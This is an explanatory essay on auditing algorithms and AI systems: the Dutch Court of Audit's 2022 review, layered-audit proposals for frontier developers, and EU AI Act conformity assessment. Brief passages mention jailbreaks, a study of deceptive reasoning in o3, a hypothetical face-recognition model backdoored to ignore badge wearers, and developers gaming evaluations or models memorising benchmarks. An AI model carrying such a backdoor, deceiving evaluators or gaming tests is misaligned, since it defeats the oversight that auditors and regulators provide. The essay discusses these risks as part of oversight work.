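The software might have passed a model audit. An auditor with only black-box access could have submitted comparable photos of people with different skin colours and compared the rejection rates. If the rates were equal, the software would have passed. But the supplier could then have changed it without telling the Office, which would have had no way to notice that the result no longer applied.

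After the audit, the Office carried out the privacy assessment, set requirements for the supplier and ruled out changes made without its knowledge. It also said it had received no complaints. Like the lack of complaints in New York, this is weak evidence, because people whose photos are refused cannot compare their treatment with other people's.

The government's answers in the Tweede Kamer list describe better evidence. When an official accepts a photo that the software advised against, linked systems keep the photo and the official's reason for 16 years. An auditor could use these records to check whether officials overrule the software more often for some groups, although the records would probably not include photos that officials also refused.

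### Predicting crime: a possible fault in the data

The police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when offences such as burglary, street robbery and drug dealing were likely. The system learned from past crime data, which can reflect where the police have looked as well as where crime happened.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug deals a month. The police patrol the first more heavily and record 20 deals there, but only 10 in the second. A system that learns from these records will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If the police respond by patrolling it more, they will record even more deals there, and the prediction will seem right.

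The Court warned of this kind of bias and found that the police did not check for it. The government replied that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by the public, which police activity does not determine. This reply is convincing for burglary, which victims often report, but less so for drug dealing, where there is often no victim to call the police.

CAS had already been through something close to a model audit. In 2021 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security read its code as part of an exploratory study and found it clear, well written and easy to follow. The Inspectorate gave no opinion on the problems the Court later raised, and a code review could hardly have settled them, because any fault lay in the data. To find it, an auditor would have to compare predictions with later crime in different neighbourhoods, preferably using a measure that does not depend on police records, such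 as a victim survey.

The list of variables could also have reassured an auditor, because the Court found that CAS did not use nationality or variables derived from it. But the justice minister explained in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026) that until 2022 CAS used neighbourhood statistics such as income distribution and socio-economic status. Such statistics can be correlated with ethnicity.

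CAS would have failed an organisational audit, since the police had neither checked for bias nor done a privacy assessment. The police had also collected nationality data that CAS never used in its calculations, which an auditor who looked only at the model's predictions would not have discovered. But the police could have dismissed such an audit as a complaint about paperwork. The government came close to doing so when it told parliament that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective, and that most of the others existed but were poorly documented. A test of the predictions would have shown whether the missing bias check mattered, but the Court did not run one.

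### All six algorithms stayed in use

The state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, called the Court's verdict firm and promised to address the shortcomings. She also asked senior IT and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use in the meantime, and all six remained in use. The external audit led to internal reviews, many of them by officers of the agencies that had failed it.

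Some agencies disputed the standard. The Social Insurance Bank argued that the framework was mainly meant for self-learning systems, whereas its algorithm followed simple rules. The Benefits department said the controls over its whole IT environment also protected the algorithm. The Court thought agencies relied too often on such general controls, because an algorithm needs specific protection against changes and manipulated data. An auditor could test the department's argument by checking who made and approved a sample of recent changes to the algorithm.

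The migration directorate's algorithm helps officials see whether a foreign national is already registered. The government said the algorithm contained no data that could lead to bias. But the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) explains in a letter to parliament that it searches by the sound of a name, and it might work better for some languages than for others. An auditor could test this with people known to appear in the register under two spellings.

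The police objected that the Court had applied the wrong privacy law and that CAS posed little risk because it made predictions about areas, not individuals, but they agreed to block some unnecessary data before it reached the system. In its afterword, the Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

There were reasons not to switch the algorithms off. The government estimated that, without its algorithm, the Enterprise Agency would have needed about 252,000 extra hours of work to process its 722,000 business support applications as quickly. The government also said it knew of no incidents caused by poor IT controls. This is a weaker reason, because an agency that does not know who has access to an algorithm may not notice misuse.

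### Why one audit could cover both levels

The Court could examine management, IT and models under a single mandate. Its assessors used one set of questions, so they could follow a problem from one level to another. In the passport case, they traced the unanswered question about bias to a weak contract. Separate auditors might have reported the weak contract and the inaccessible model without connecting them.

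The Court also showed the agencies its findings before publication. It removed a draft statement that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy after the Office proved otherwise. Unlike the results of AstraZeneca's audit, which stayed inside the company, the Court's final report went to parliament and was published, so members of parliament could question ministers about individual algorithms.

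The method would be harder to apply to modern AI. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees and programs that match records, which an auditor can understand by reading their rules. The other two were the passport software and CAS, neither of which made decisions automatically. The Court could not examine the internal workings of the passport software, and inspecting CAS did not establish whether it was biased. The audit was therefore least conclusive for the systems most like those that AI companies now build. A private company may also be less willing than a government agency to open its models and records.

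### Later audits and other countries

The Court has continued to audit algorithms. According to a government letter to parliament, Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the Court was examining three that year, as it had in previous years. In 2024 it found weak IT controls around an algorithm used in border checks. By September of that year it was auditing the migration directorate's search algorithm again, and its May 2026 report on the justice ministry covers another police algorithm, iTrechter.

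The Court also surveyed AI use across central government in 2024. It found that 70 departments and agencies were using AI and that most systems were classed as minimal risk, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* records that the police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation. In March 2026 the justice minister said that its practical benefit was unclear and that fixing its shortcomings would not be worth the effort. The minister credited the police's own quality reviews and did not mention the Court's audit from more than three years earlier.

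The Dutch government said in 2022 that it would draw on the Court's framework for its own guidance on using algorithms. The framework has also circulated abroad. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* presented it in the journal of INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, and the EUROSAI IT Working Group, which brings together European audit offices, has published a summary. These publications do not show that another country's audit office has used the framework in an audit.

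## Proposals to audit in layers, 2023 and 2025

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined agencies and their algorithms together, but most of those algorithms were simple enough to read. In 2023 Mökander and Floridi, who had followed AstraZeneca's audit, joined Jonas Schuett and Hannah Rose Kirk in proposing a way to audit large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, at both levels. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues set out how companies building the most capable models could set up audits of their own. Neither team tested its plan on a company, so neither can show that layered audits catch more failures than audits at one level.

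### Three layers for a model with many uses

An auditor of hiring software knows the software's purpose, but a language model has no fixed purpose. One company trains it, and many others adapt it to translate contracts, write code or answer patients' questions. The developer cannot foresee all these uses, and the companies that adapt the model often cannot see what went into it.

The four researchers therefore proposed separate audits of the developer, the model before release, and the products other companies build on it.

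| Layer | Tasks | Access | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Review governance and quality management, create a record of the model's development, map responsibilities | Staff, documents, facilities, training data and methods | Full report to managers and directors; selected evidence for regulators and product builders |
| Model | Test capabilities and limitations, review training data | The model and its training data, but not the company's internal processes | Report on limitations, used for redesign, licence terms and guidance to product builders |
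| Application | Check that the product's purpose is legal and suits the model, assess its effects before and after release | Inputs, outputs and public information | Public results, at least in summary; logs of the product's effects |

Model auditors need to choose qualities they can test without knowing the final product. The researchers say each quality must relate to a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to products, and be measurable with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected inputs), information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. They leave discrimination largely to application audits, because what counts as unjust depends on the country and the setting.

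They would make organisational and model audits compulsory for every company that builds and distributes language models, but would use application audits more selectively.

"White-box" access usually means access to only the model and its internals. The proposal's four researchers borrow a scale that classes this as medium-level access, and their white-box level also includes the company's internal processes. If a developer signed a contract promising white-box access, then handed over the weights but withheld the minutes of its release meeting, the two sides could disagree about whether it had kept its promise.

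### From seven claims to two levels

The researchers derive their design from seven claims, in paraphrase:

1. Checking compliance with fixed rules is not enough.
2. The auditors must be external.
3. Developers and auditors must actively cooperate.
4. Audits must cover both the organisation and the technology.
5. Existing methods for auditing technology need major changes.
6. Model audits are key to finding a model's limitations and telling others about them.
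7. Monitoring must continue after release.

Claim 4 gives the main reason for combining levels. Some problems begin with a company's decisions, such as which training data to collect, and an auditor can find them early by reviewing those decisions. But a review of procedures cannot reveal everything a model will do once people use it, so someone also has to test the model.

Claim 7 connects the two levels. A test before release assesses the model only as it is at that time. Developers may later retrain it, users may find new uses for it, and abilities may emerge that nobody tested for. Someone therefore has to monitor the products in use and report what they learn to the people who can change the model. The researchers argue that only an organisational audit can verify whether the developer has a plan for this.

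Claims 2 and 3 concern the auditors. Internal auditors may collude with colleagues, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business, so the researchers want external auditors. But external auditors cannot obtain weights, training data or minutes unless the developer provides them, and they may need the developer's expertise to run the tests. The researchers do not spell this out, but an auditor who depends on the developer for a model has to know how the developer chose what to hand over, which is a question about the organisation even if the auditor only wants to report on the model.

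One objection is that auditors should examine only products, because products are what harm people. The researchers call this a false dichotomy, because developers can address some foreseeable risks that product builders cannot. For example, a clinic that pays to use a model cannot remove private patient records from the data that trained it.

Claim 3 is the weakest of these four. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that audits are most effective when both sides cooperate, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Outside researchers found that commercial software for classifying gender in photographs was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. They tested the products without the vendors' help, and the vendors quickly improved their software after the findings were published. Auditors probably need cooperation to examine a company's decisions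 or a model's internals, but publicity may be enough to get some faults in behaviour fixed.

### One medical finding in all three layers

Under the proposal, the output of each audit becomes an input to the others. The following invented case shows how this could work.

A model auditor begins with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including healthcare. That is an average of 21 or 22 questions per area. If the model answers 12 of 21 health questions truthfully, its score is 57%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is roughly

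1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.21, or 21 percentage points.

The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 78%. The auditor therefore adds 1,000 medical questions, and the model answers 570 of them truthfully. The score is still 57%, but the margin of error is now about 3 points. The auditor can report with some confidence that the model is unreliable on medicine.

The developer uses this report to improve the model. It also adds a licence condition that nobody may use the model for medical advice without a clinician's review.

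Another company has built a symptom checker on the model. Its application auditor reads the model auditor's report and asks what the company has done about the weakness. The company has connected the model to a medical handbook, and a nurse reviews every answer about medication. The application auditor accepts these safeguards, and the product goes on sale.

Three months later, the product's logs show that the nurses keep correcting doses for children, which the handbook barely covers. The company sends the logs to the developer, who should now improve the model or strengthen the warning.

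The organisational auditor checks whether the developer did either by finding out who receives such logs and tracing each log in a sample to a decision. If the logs about children's doses sat unread in a shared mailbox for four months, the developer did nothing about real problems that the other two audits found.

The organisational audit can also inform the model audit. While assembling the record of the model's development, the organisational auditor may discover that the training data included the TruthfulQA questions, which an auditor who saw only the model's outputs could easily miss. The model may have memorised the answers, so the model auditor should disregard the TruthfulQA score and rely on the new questions.

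### Gaps in the 2023 proposal

The researchers acknowledge that their layers overlap. Training data, for instance, is part of both the organisational audit, which covers how the developer collected it, and the model audit, which covers its contents. They also expect that different firms may audit different layers, because each layer requires different skills. Each firm could then assume that the other had checked the data.

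A measure may also fail to capture the quality the auditor wants to assess, which is a problem of construct validity. A high score on TruthfulQA does not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field, and any score becomes less informative once developers aim for it. Adding layers does not solve this. If the model auditor reports a misleading score, the application auditor may rely on it because it comes from an audit.

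The proposal leaves open who should do the auditing and describes five possibilities: private firms paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body, a non-profit organisation and an international organisation. Private firms are under pressure to innovate, which helps in a fast-moving field, but they depend on good relations with their clients. A government agency could be more independent, but it might be slow, and other countries might not accept its judgement.

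The proposals also do not resolve the tension between independence and cooperation. Auditors would both verify a developer's claims and help shape its future models. An auditor who recommends a safeguard one year and assesses it the next is partly judging their own advice. A developer could hire different people to advise and to audit, but the auditors would then know less about how the safeguard works.

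The researchers considered organisational audits of the companies that build products, but left them out because there are so many such companies. In the medical example, an application auditor would confirm that the symptom checker has a review procedure, but nobody would audit the company's wider management. This seems a serious omission in light of the New York hiring law, since a hiring tool's effect depends heavily on what the employer does with its scores.

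The proposal is also inconsistent about which risks it covers. The researchers say the three layers together are enough to identify the risks of language models, but later accept that the layers miss some, such as job losses from automation.

### Internal audit at a frontier developer

The 2023 proposal relies on external auditors because its authors doubt that internal ones can provide enough assurance. Gomez and colleagues explore what internal auditors could do. An internal audit function examines a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and financial firms commonly have one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supplements the AI Act, expects developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance.

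Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing assurance at frontier developers covered the whole company. Outside evaluators tested particular models and safeguards, and other firms certified security practices.

Gomez and colleagues also divide audits into three layers, but they replace the application layer with a system layer, which includes examining how the company protects its model weights. This change reflects their greater concern with catastrophes, including ones that could happen before a product exists, such as the theft of an unreleased model. The 2023 proposal deals mostly with harms that reach the public through products, such as misinformation.

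Their auditors would begin with a risk and trace how it could lead to harm. Take the risk that someone uses a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer has several chances to prevent it or limit the damage, and Gomez and colleagues turn five of them into subjects for an audit:

- the tests for dangerous hacking abilities (model layer)
- the filter that blocks harmful outputs (model layer)
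- monitoring for misuse after release (system layer)
- the response to an incident (system layer)
- the decision to release the model (organisational layer)

Every audit concerns the same possible attack, which connects the layers more concretely than passing reports from one auditor to another. Some individual checks also connect two layers. For example, an auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the safety-tested model and the model on sale. If they differ, the managers who approved the release may have relied on tests of a different model.

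### Cost, friction and how fast findings go stale

Gomez and colleagues compare the layers by how much an audit costs, how much it disrupts releases and how quickly its findings go out of date. They rate model audits high on all three. These audits need scarce specialists and secure equipment and can delay a release. Their findings go out of date quickly because developers change their models and users discover new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

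System-level audits rate medium on all three. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work, usually without delaying a release. Logging and access controls also change more slowly than models.

Organisational audits rate low on all three. Auditors mostly interview people and read documents, and Gomez and colleagues expect committees and reporting lines to change rarely.

An audit that combines the layers costs the most but causes only medium disruption, because auditors can schedule its parts around important releases. Gomez and colleagues expect its findings to become outdated slowly, since controls in one layer may reveal or compensate for a weakness in another.

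These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and two of them are doubtful. A combined audit cannot keep an old model test up to date, although it may help the company notice that the test is outdated. Frontier developers can also change quickly as organisations. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warn that such growth can disrupt established procedures before the next annual audit.

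### Equifax: policies that staff did not follow

Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 data breach at Equifax to show why a company should not rely on an organisational audit alone, even though these ratings favour it on cost, disruption and durability. The credit bureau had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but its staff failed to patch known software vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have concluded that the company was managing the risk.

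The Equifax breach exposed the records of 145 million Americans. After a 14-month investigation, Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee called it "entirely preventable" (*Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). They described a gap between developing IT policy and carrying it out (SiliconANGLE, 2018). They also found that Equifax had left a digital certificate expired for 19 months, so it could not see the attackers taking data. A system-level auditor might have discovered this by sending harmless test data out of the network and checking whether anyone noticed.

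A Senate investigation complicates the example. Equifax had no separate formal patching policy until 2015, and an audit at that time found that the company was not following it, according to *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* (Bushell-Embling, 2019). Nobody carried out a follow-up audit. The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach* quotes an internal audit, apparently the same one, that called the company's measures "not adequately designed" for timely patching. More than 8,500 vulnerabilities had gone unaddressed for at least 90 days.

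Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, who joined after the breach, rightly objected that a breach does not prove that a company had no security programme or failed to take security seriously. The earlier audit is better evidence of the company's failings than the breach.

Equifax's paperwork was less sound than short accounts of the breach suggest, and an internal audit had found the weakness about two years earlier. The case supports testing controls as well as reading policies, but it also shows that a company can learn of a serious problem from an internal audit and still fail to fix it. Gomez and colleagues include follow-up in their design, with auditors reporting findings to the board and checking that managers have dealt with them.

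### How often to audit

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between how often auditors revise their plan and how often they carry out each audit. Revising the plan takes relatively few resources, mostly the time of the head of internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional body, requires the risk assessment underlying the plan to be done at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter.

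Risks at a frontier developer can change before the next annual audit plan is written. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend at least updating the plan during the year.

The audits themselves are more expensive. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider this suitable for organisational audits and stable system controls, but not for models. They cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so three could occur between annual audits.

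For models and fast-changing system controls, they suggest auditing every three or six months, but mainly after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in capability. More frequent audits would pull safety staff away from their work to answer questions and find documents. After a sudden problem, auditors could instead do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though even that would take up about 40% to 50% of the time between major releases.

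Software can check some system controls continuously, such as whether the right people have access to a model. This is faster and less disruptive, but the company has to build and maintain the software, and someone has to audit it too.

### In-house, outsourced or shared staff

In-house auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may trust them less. Employees who helped to design a control should not audit it until some time has passed.

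An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies. It looks more independent, but it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting or software to the same client. It knows less about how the developer works, and the developer has to share more secrets with it.

Gomez and colleagues favour an arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company controls the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular tasks. This could combine inside knowledge with outside expertise, but everyone would need to know who was responsible for each finding.

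They give the example of Monzo, a British bank that outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Monzo's experience shows that a company can change its arrangement as it grows, but it doesn't show which arrangement produces better audits.

Shared staffing may also look more independent than it is. Gomez and colleagues suggest that only the internal auditors, or even only the chief audit executive, might see the most sensitive evidence. The outside specialists would then rely on checklists and answers from inside the company. They could judge whether those answers were consistent, but not whether they were true. This would not meet the 2023 proposal's requirement that external auditors have enough access to reach their own conclusions.

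### What each auditor may see

Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four types, which they take from earlier work on compliance reviews. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to manage risk. Procedural information, such as system documentation, shows how it has designed its controls. Operational information, including interviews and incident records, shows what staff do in practice. Technical information, including weights, logs and test results, shows how the technology behaves.

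Auditors can sometimes reach a useful but limited conclusion with little access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to make it dangerous. METR recommended changes to the method without examining the weights or testing the model itself.

Leaked weights or details of safeguards could help an attacker, so Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of access. General auditors would read policies, governance documents and staff records on the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would examine weights, security incidents and the results of dangerous-capability tests in a "clean room", a closed computing environment where the company would record their activity and from which they could not export data. For the most sensitive material, they might have to visit a secure room at the company's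 headquarters.

The company can also limit how long an evaluator has access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models to study deceptive behaviour.

Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who still cannot see enough should offer only "limited" assurance instead of the usual "reasonable" assurance, and explain why. A 2026 proposal goes further and would grade audits of frontier developers at four AI Assurance Levels.

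Tiered access protects secrets, but it can separate pieces of evidence that an auditor needs to compare. For example, the board's minutes might record that a model passed its safety tests, while the test logs contain several serious failures. If the general auditor sees only the minutes and the technical evaluator sees only the logs, neither would notice the contradiction alone. Someone with access to both, such as the chief audit executive, would have to compare them. Otherwise the company could learn little more from auditing at two levels than it would from two unrelated audits.

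### Is technical access enough?

In October 2026, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues approached the same question from the technical side in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They examined what is required to audit robustness, which is whether an AI system continues to behave acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. They concluded that "technical auditability alone is insufficient" and that people with the right expertise, independence and authority also have to interpret the evidence and act on it.

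A review of 2,890 records selected 74 studies and derived 43 general requirements from them. Some concern the model, such as testing it with corrupted data. Others concern the organisation, such as deciding in advance who investigates a problem and who may let the system keep running. In a later survey, 128 practitioners gave 5,504 ratings of these requirements, and 81.2% of the ratings were in agreement.

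Comments from two respondents led the researchers to add a requirement on models, data and services from outside suppliers. An auditor should identify these dependencies, consider what would happen if they failed or changed, and say how a lack of access to them limits the audit's conclusion. For example, the agency using the Dutch passport software could not say which variables it contained.

The survey is modest evidence because about 81% of respondents had at most three years' experience assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third reported having done either. People may also readily agree that an audit should have good data, clear responsibilities and independent reviewers. Independent review received 75.8% agreement, well below the 87.5% for checking data quality, which suggests respondents were somewhat less sure about the organisational side.

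The study is not fully independent support for layered auditing either. It agrees with the 2023 proposal partly because it used that proposal as a source for several organisational requirements, including independent auditors and clear responsibility for risk decisions. The project also received money from Deloitte, a professional services firm, though the researchers state that Deloitte had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication.

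Owotogbe and colleagues accept that agreement with a list of requirements does not show that using the list improves an audit. They suggest asking several auditors to assess the same AI system and, where feasible, comparing their work with audits done without the list. Researchers could test layered auditing similarly, by planting known faults in a company's model and procedures and comparing how many a model auditor, an organisational auditor and a combined team found with the same budget.

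## The EU AI Act: quality management, documentation and access to models

Companies were free to ignore the 2023 and 2025 proposals for layered audits. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes parts of both organisational oversight and model-level inspection legally required. It has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Both sets of rules cover the company as well as its technology, but in many cases the company checks its own compliance.

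### What Article 17 requires of the company

The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, must have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. *Article 17*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists 13 things the quality management system must include. These include procedures for testing, managing data, monitoring the product after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The last item is an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for under each of the other 12.

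Some of these items connect the company's management to its product. For example, the company must decide which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often. If its procedure requires a full test of every new version, but the documentation for version 3 contains only the results for version 2, an assessor can identify a fault in the company's management from the product's documentation.

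Article 17 does not require developers to establish an internal audit, although Verma and colleagues write that the Act also requires one. A company could satisfy the article's accountability item by naming a responsible manager, even if nobody independent checks that manager's work.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. *Article 43* sets out when the provider may assess the system itself and when it needs a notified body (an authorised independent assessor).

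Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The first, biometrics, covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical characteristics or infer their emotions. It is the only area in which a system can require assessment by a notified body. A biometrics provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to support the law, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If no such standards or specifications exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system.

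The standards are late, as legislators acknowledged in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Until they are ready, a biometrics provider can avoid an outside assessment only by following specifications from the Commission, if it issues any. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce the number of outside assessments.

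In the other seven areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement, providers assess themselves. Article 43 does not provide for notified bodies to evaluate systems for hiring or grading students, although Verma and colleagues describe them doing so. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its own management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the documentation matches how it developed the system and plans to monitor it. A company selling hiring software in Europe will have to examine far more than New York's impact ratio, but no outsider has to confirm what it finds. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these areas if self-assessment works badly and there are enough notified bodies.

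AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the existing safety procedure for that product. Article 43 originally added the AI Act's rules on data, testing and model access to that procedure, but not its rules on assessing the management system. The Omnibus added those too. An outside assessor of an AI medical device now has to examine both the management system and the model under the Act, although legislators described the change as a technical correction. Manufacturers can still avoid an outside assessment where the product's own safety law lets them rely on standards.

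### A face-recognition system goes through Annex VII

Suppose a company sells software that watches casino entrances for gamblers who have asked to be kept out. It has not applied harmonised standards, so it needs a notified body and follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

The company chooses a notified body and sends it the documents describing its management system, a list of the AI systems that the management system covers, and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.

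The notified body first decides whether the management system satisfies Article 17. The company's rules require developers to test every version on faces that resemble those of real casino visitors, and it has named the manager who approves the tests. These arrangements look adequate as documented.

Next, the notified body examines the technical documentation for the face-recognition software. The company tested the software on 10,000 photos of people it should have recognised, and it missed 78 (0.78%), which is below the company's own limit of 1%. The assessors are allowed to require further evidence, so they ask for the results by age.

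| Age | Photos tested | People missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 9,500 | 38 | 0.4% |
| 65 and over | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 78 | 0.78% |

Chance does not explain the difference, because the margin of error for the older group is only about 2.4 percentage points. The overall figure looks acceptable because only 5% of the test photos show older people. If 30% of the gamblers on a real exclusion list are 65 or over, the software will miss

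0.70 × 0.4% + 0.30 × 8% ≈ 2.7%

of the people it should recognise, almost three times the company's limit.

The notified body can require the company to run further tests. If the assessors are not satisfied with the company's tests, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, relied on agencies' own checks for bias and often found that the agencies had not made any.

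Where relevant and necessary, the assessors can also have full access to the company's training and testing data. They find that the training data also contains few older faces. Someone either ignored the company's rule about representative faces or never applied it to the training data. By following up a weakness in the model, the assessors have found a weakness in the management system they had already approved. Annex VII does not specify how this should change their earlier decision, although they can pursue the problem in later audits.

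The company retrains the software, but it still misses some older women at certain entrances, and the assessors cannot tell why from the data or the documentation. They might get access to the trained model and its parameters only at this point. Access must be necessary to judge whether the software complies, and the assessors must have exhausted all other reasonable means and give reasons for their request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

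Making white-box access a last resort protects the company's secrets, and testing the software's outputs will often be enough to reveal its errors. But assessors can justify requesting this access only if they already suspect something. A dishonest developer could train the model to ignore anyone wearing a particular badge. Ordinary tests would probably not include the badge, so the assessors would see no need to look inside the model.

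If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, which can carry conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse and explain why. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the software before applying again.

Assessment continues after the notified body issues the certificate. The company must report planned changes to its management system and any change to the software that could affect compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning, changes that the company planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the software again. The company must let it into the premises where staff design and test the software. The assessors could therefore check whether developers now follow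 the rule about representative faces and whether the software has improved.

The procedure varies in two cases. When the police or immigration authorities intend to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. Under the Omnibus, if one company builds both a general-purpose model and a biometric system that runs on it, the company applies to the Commission, which delegates the assessment to a notified body.

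### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Many companies already seek certificates for their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how organisations that build or use AI manage it. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation has, among other things, set policies and objectives, assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, audited itself and corrected its shortcomings.

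A certificate shows that the organisation manages AI in this way within a stated scope, such as one division or group of services. The casino company could hold one even if its software missed 8% of older gamblers, because a certificate does not show that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers typically publish ISO certificates through online "trust centres", along with SOC 2 reports, which cover security controls. Customers should check a certificate's scope, because ISO certificates for information security are issued under a different standard from ISO/IEC 42001.

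European standards bodies are drafting their own standard for Article 17, prEN 18286. The text of *prEN 18286* from ELOT, the Greek standards organisation, treats quality as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. It also links the management system to one or more specific AI systems that the company intends to sell or put into use. This is the main difference from ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation sets its own objectives for AI. A company could manage AI consistently towards those objectives and still sell a product that breaks the law.

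The European standard would also have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that once the EU has cited the finished standard in its Official Journal, a company following the mandatory clauses would benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities would presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

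Those requirements concern the management system, so even if the casino company followed the standard perfectly, it would still have to show that its software is accurate. The company also could not avoid a notified body by following this standard alone, because Article 43 makes that depend on harmonised standards for the product requirements, which are in a different part of the Act.

A separate draft standard, prEN 18285, covers assessors. It sets out the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement, and should help notified bodies apply Annex VII consistently, according to VDE, a German engineering and standards association.

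### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Annex VII does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Article 55 instead places duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 does not require them to use outside evaluators.

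The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is more worrying, because a developer may have to judge that its new model is no riskier than the comparable one before any outsider has tested the new model.

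Commitment 8 of the Code deals with the organisation. According to Gomez and colleagues, it requires signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for checking how they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risk. The results of these checks go to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories may assign the checks to their internal auditors.

The Code therefore provides for external testing of the model but allows internal checks of the organisation, although the 2023 proposal expressed doubt that internal auditors could provide enough assurance.

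Signing the Code also provides less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Developers that do not sign must still meet their obligations. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, expects developers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

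### When the Commission can examine a model itself

The AI Office can begin by demanding documents and information from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if this information is not enough to judge compliance, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

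The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the practical arrangements for access in July 2026. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach, but it must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise see the test questions and adjust the model before the next round.

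These powers are much stronger than those of the assessors in the casino example, who might see the model's parameters only after all other ways of checking the system had failed. But the casino company cannot sell its software without an assessment, whereas an AI developer may never face an Article 92 evaluation.

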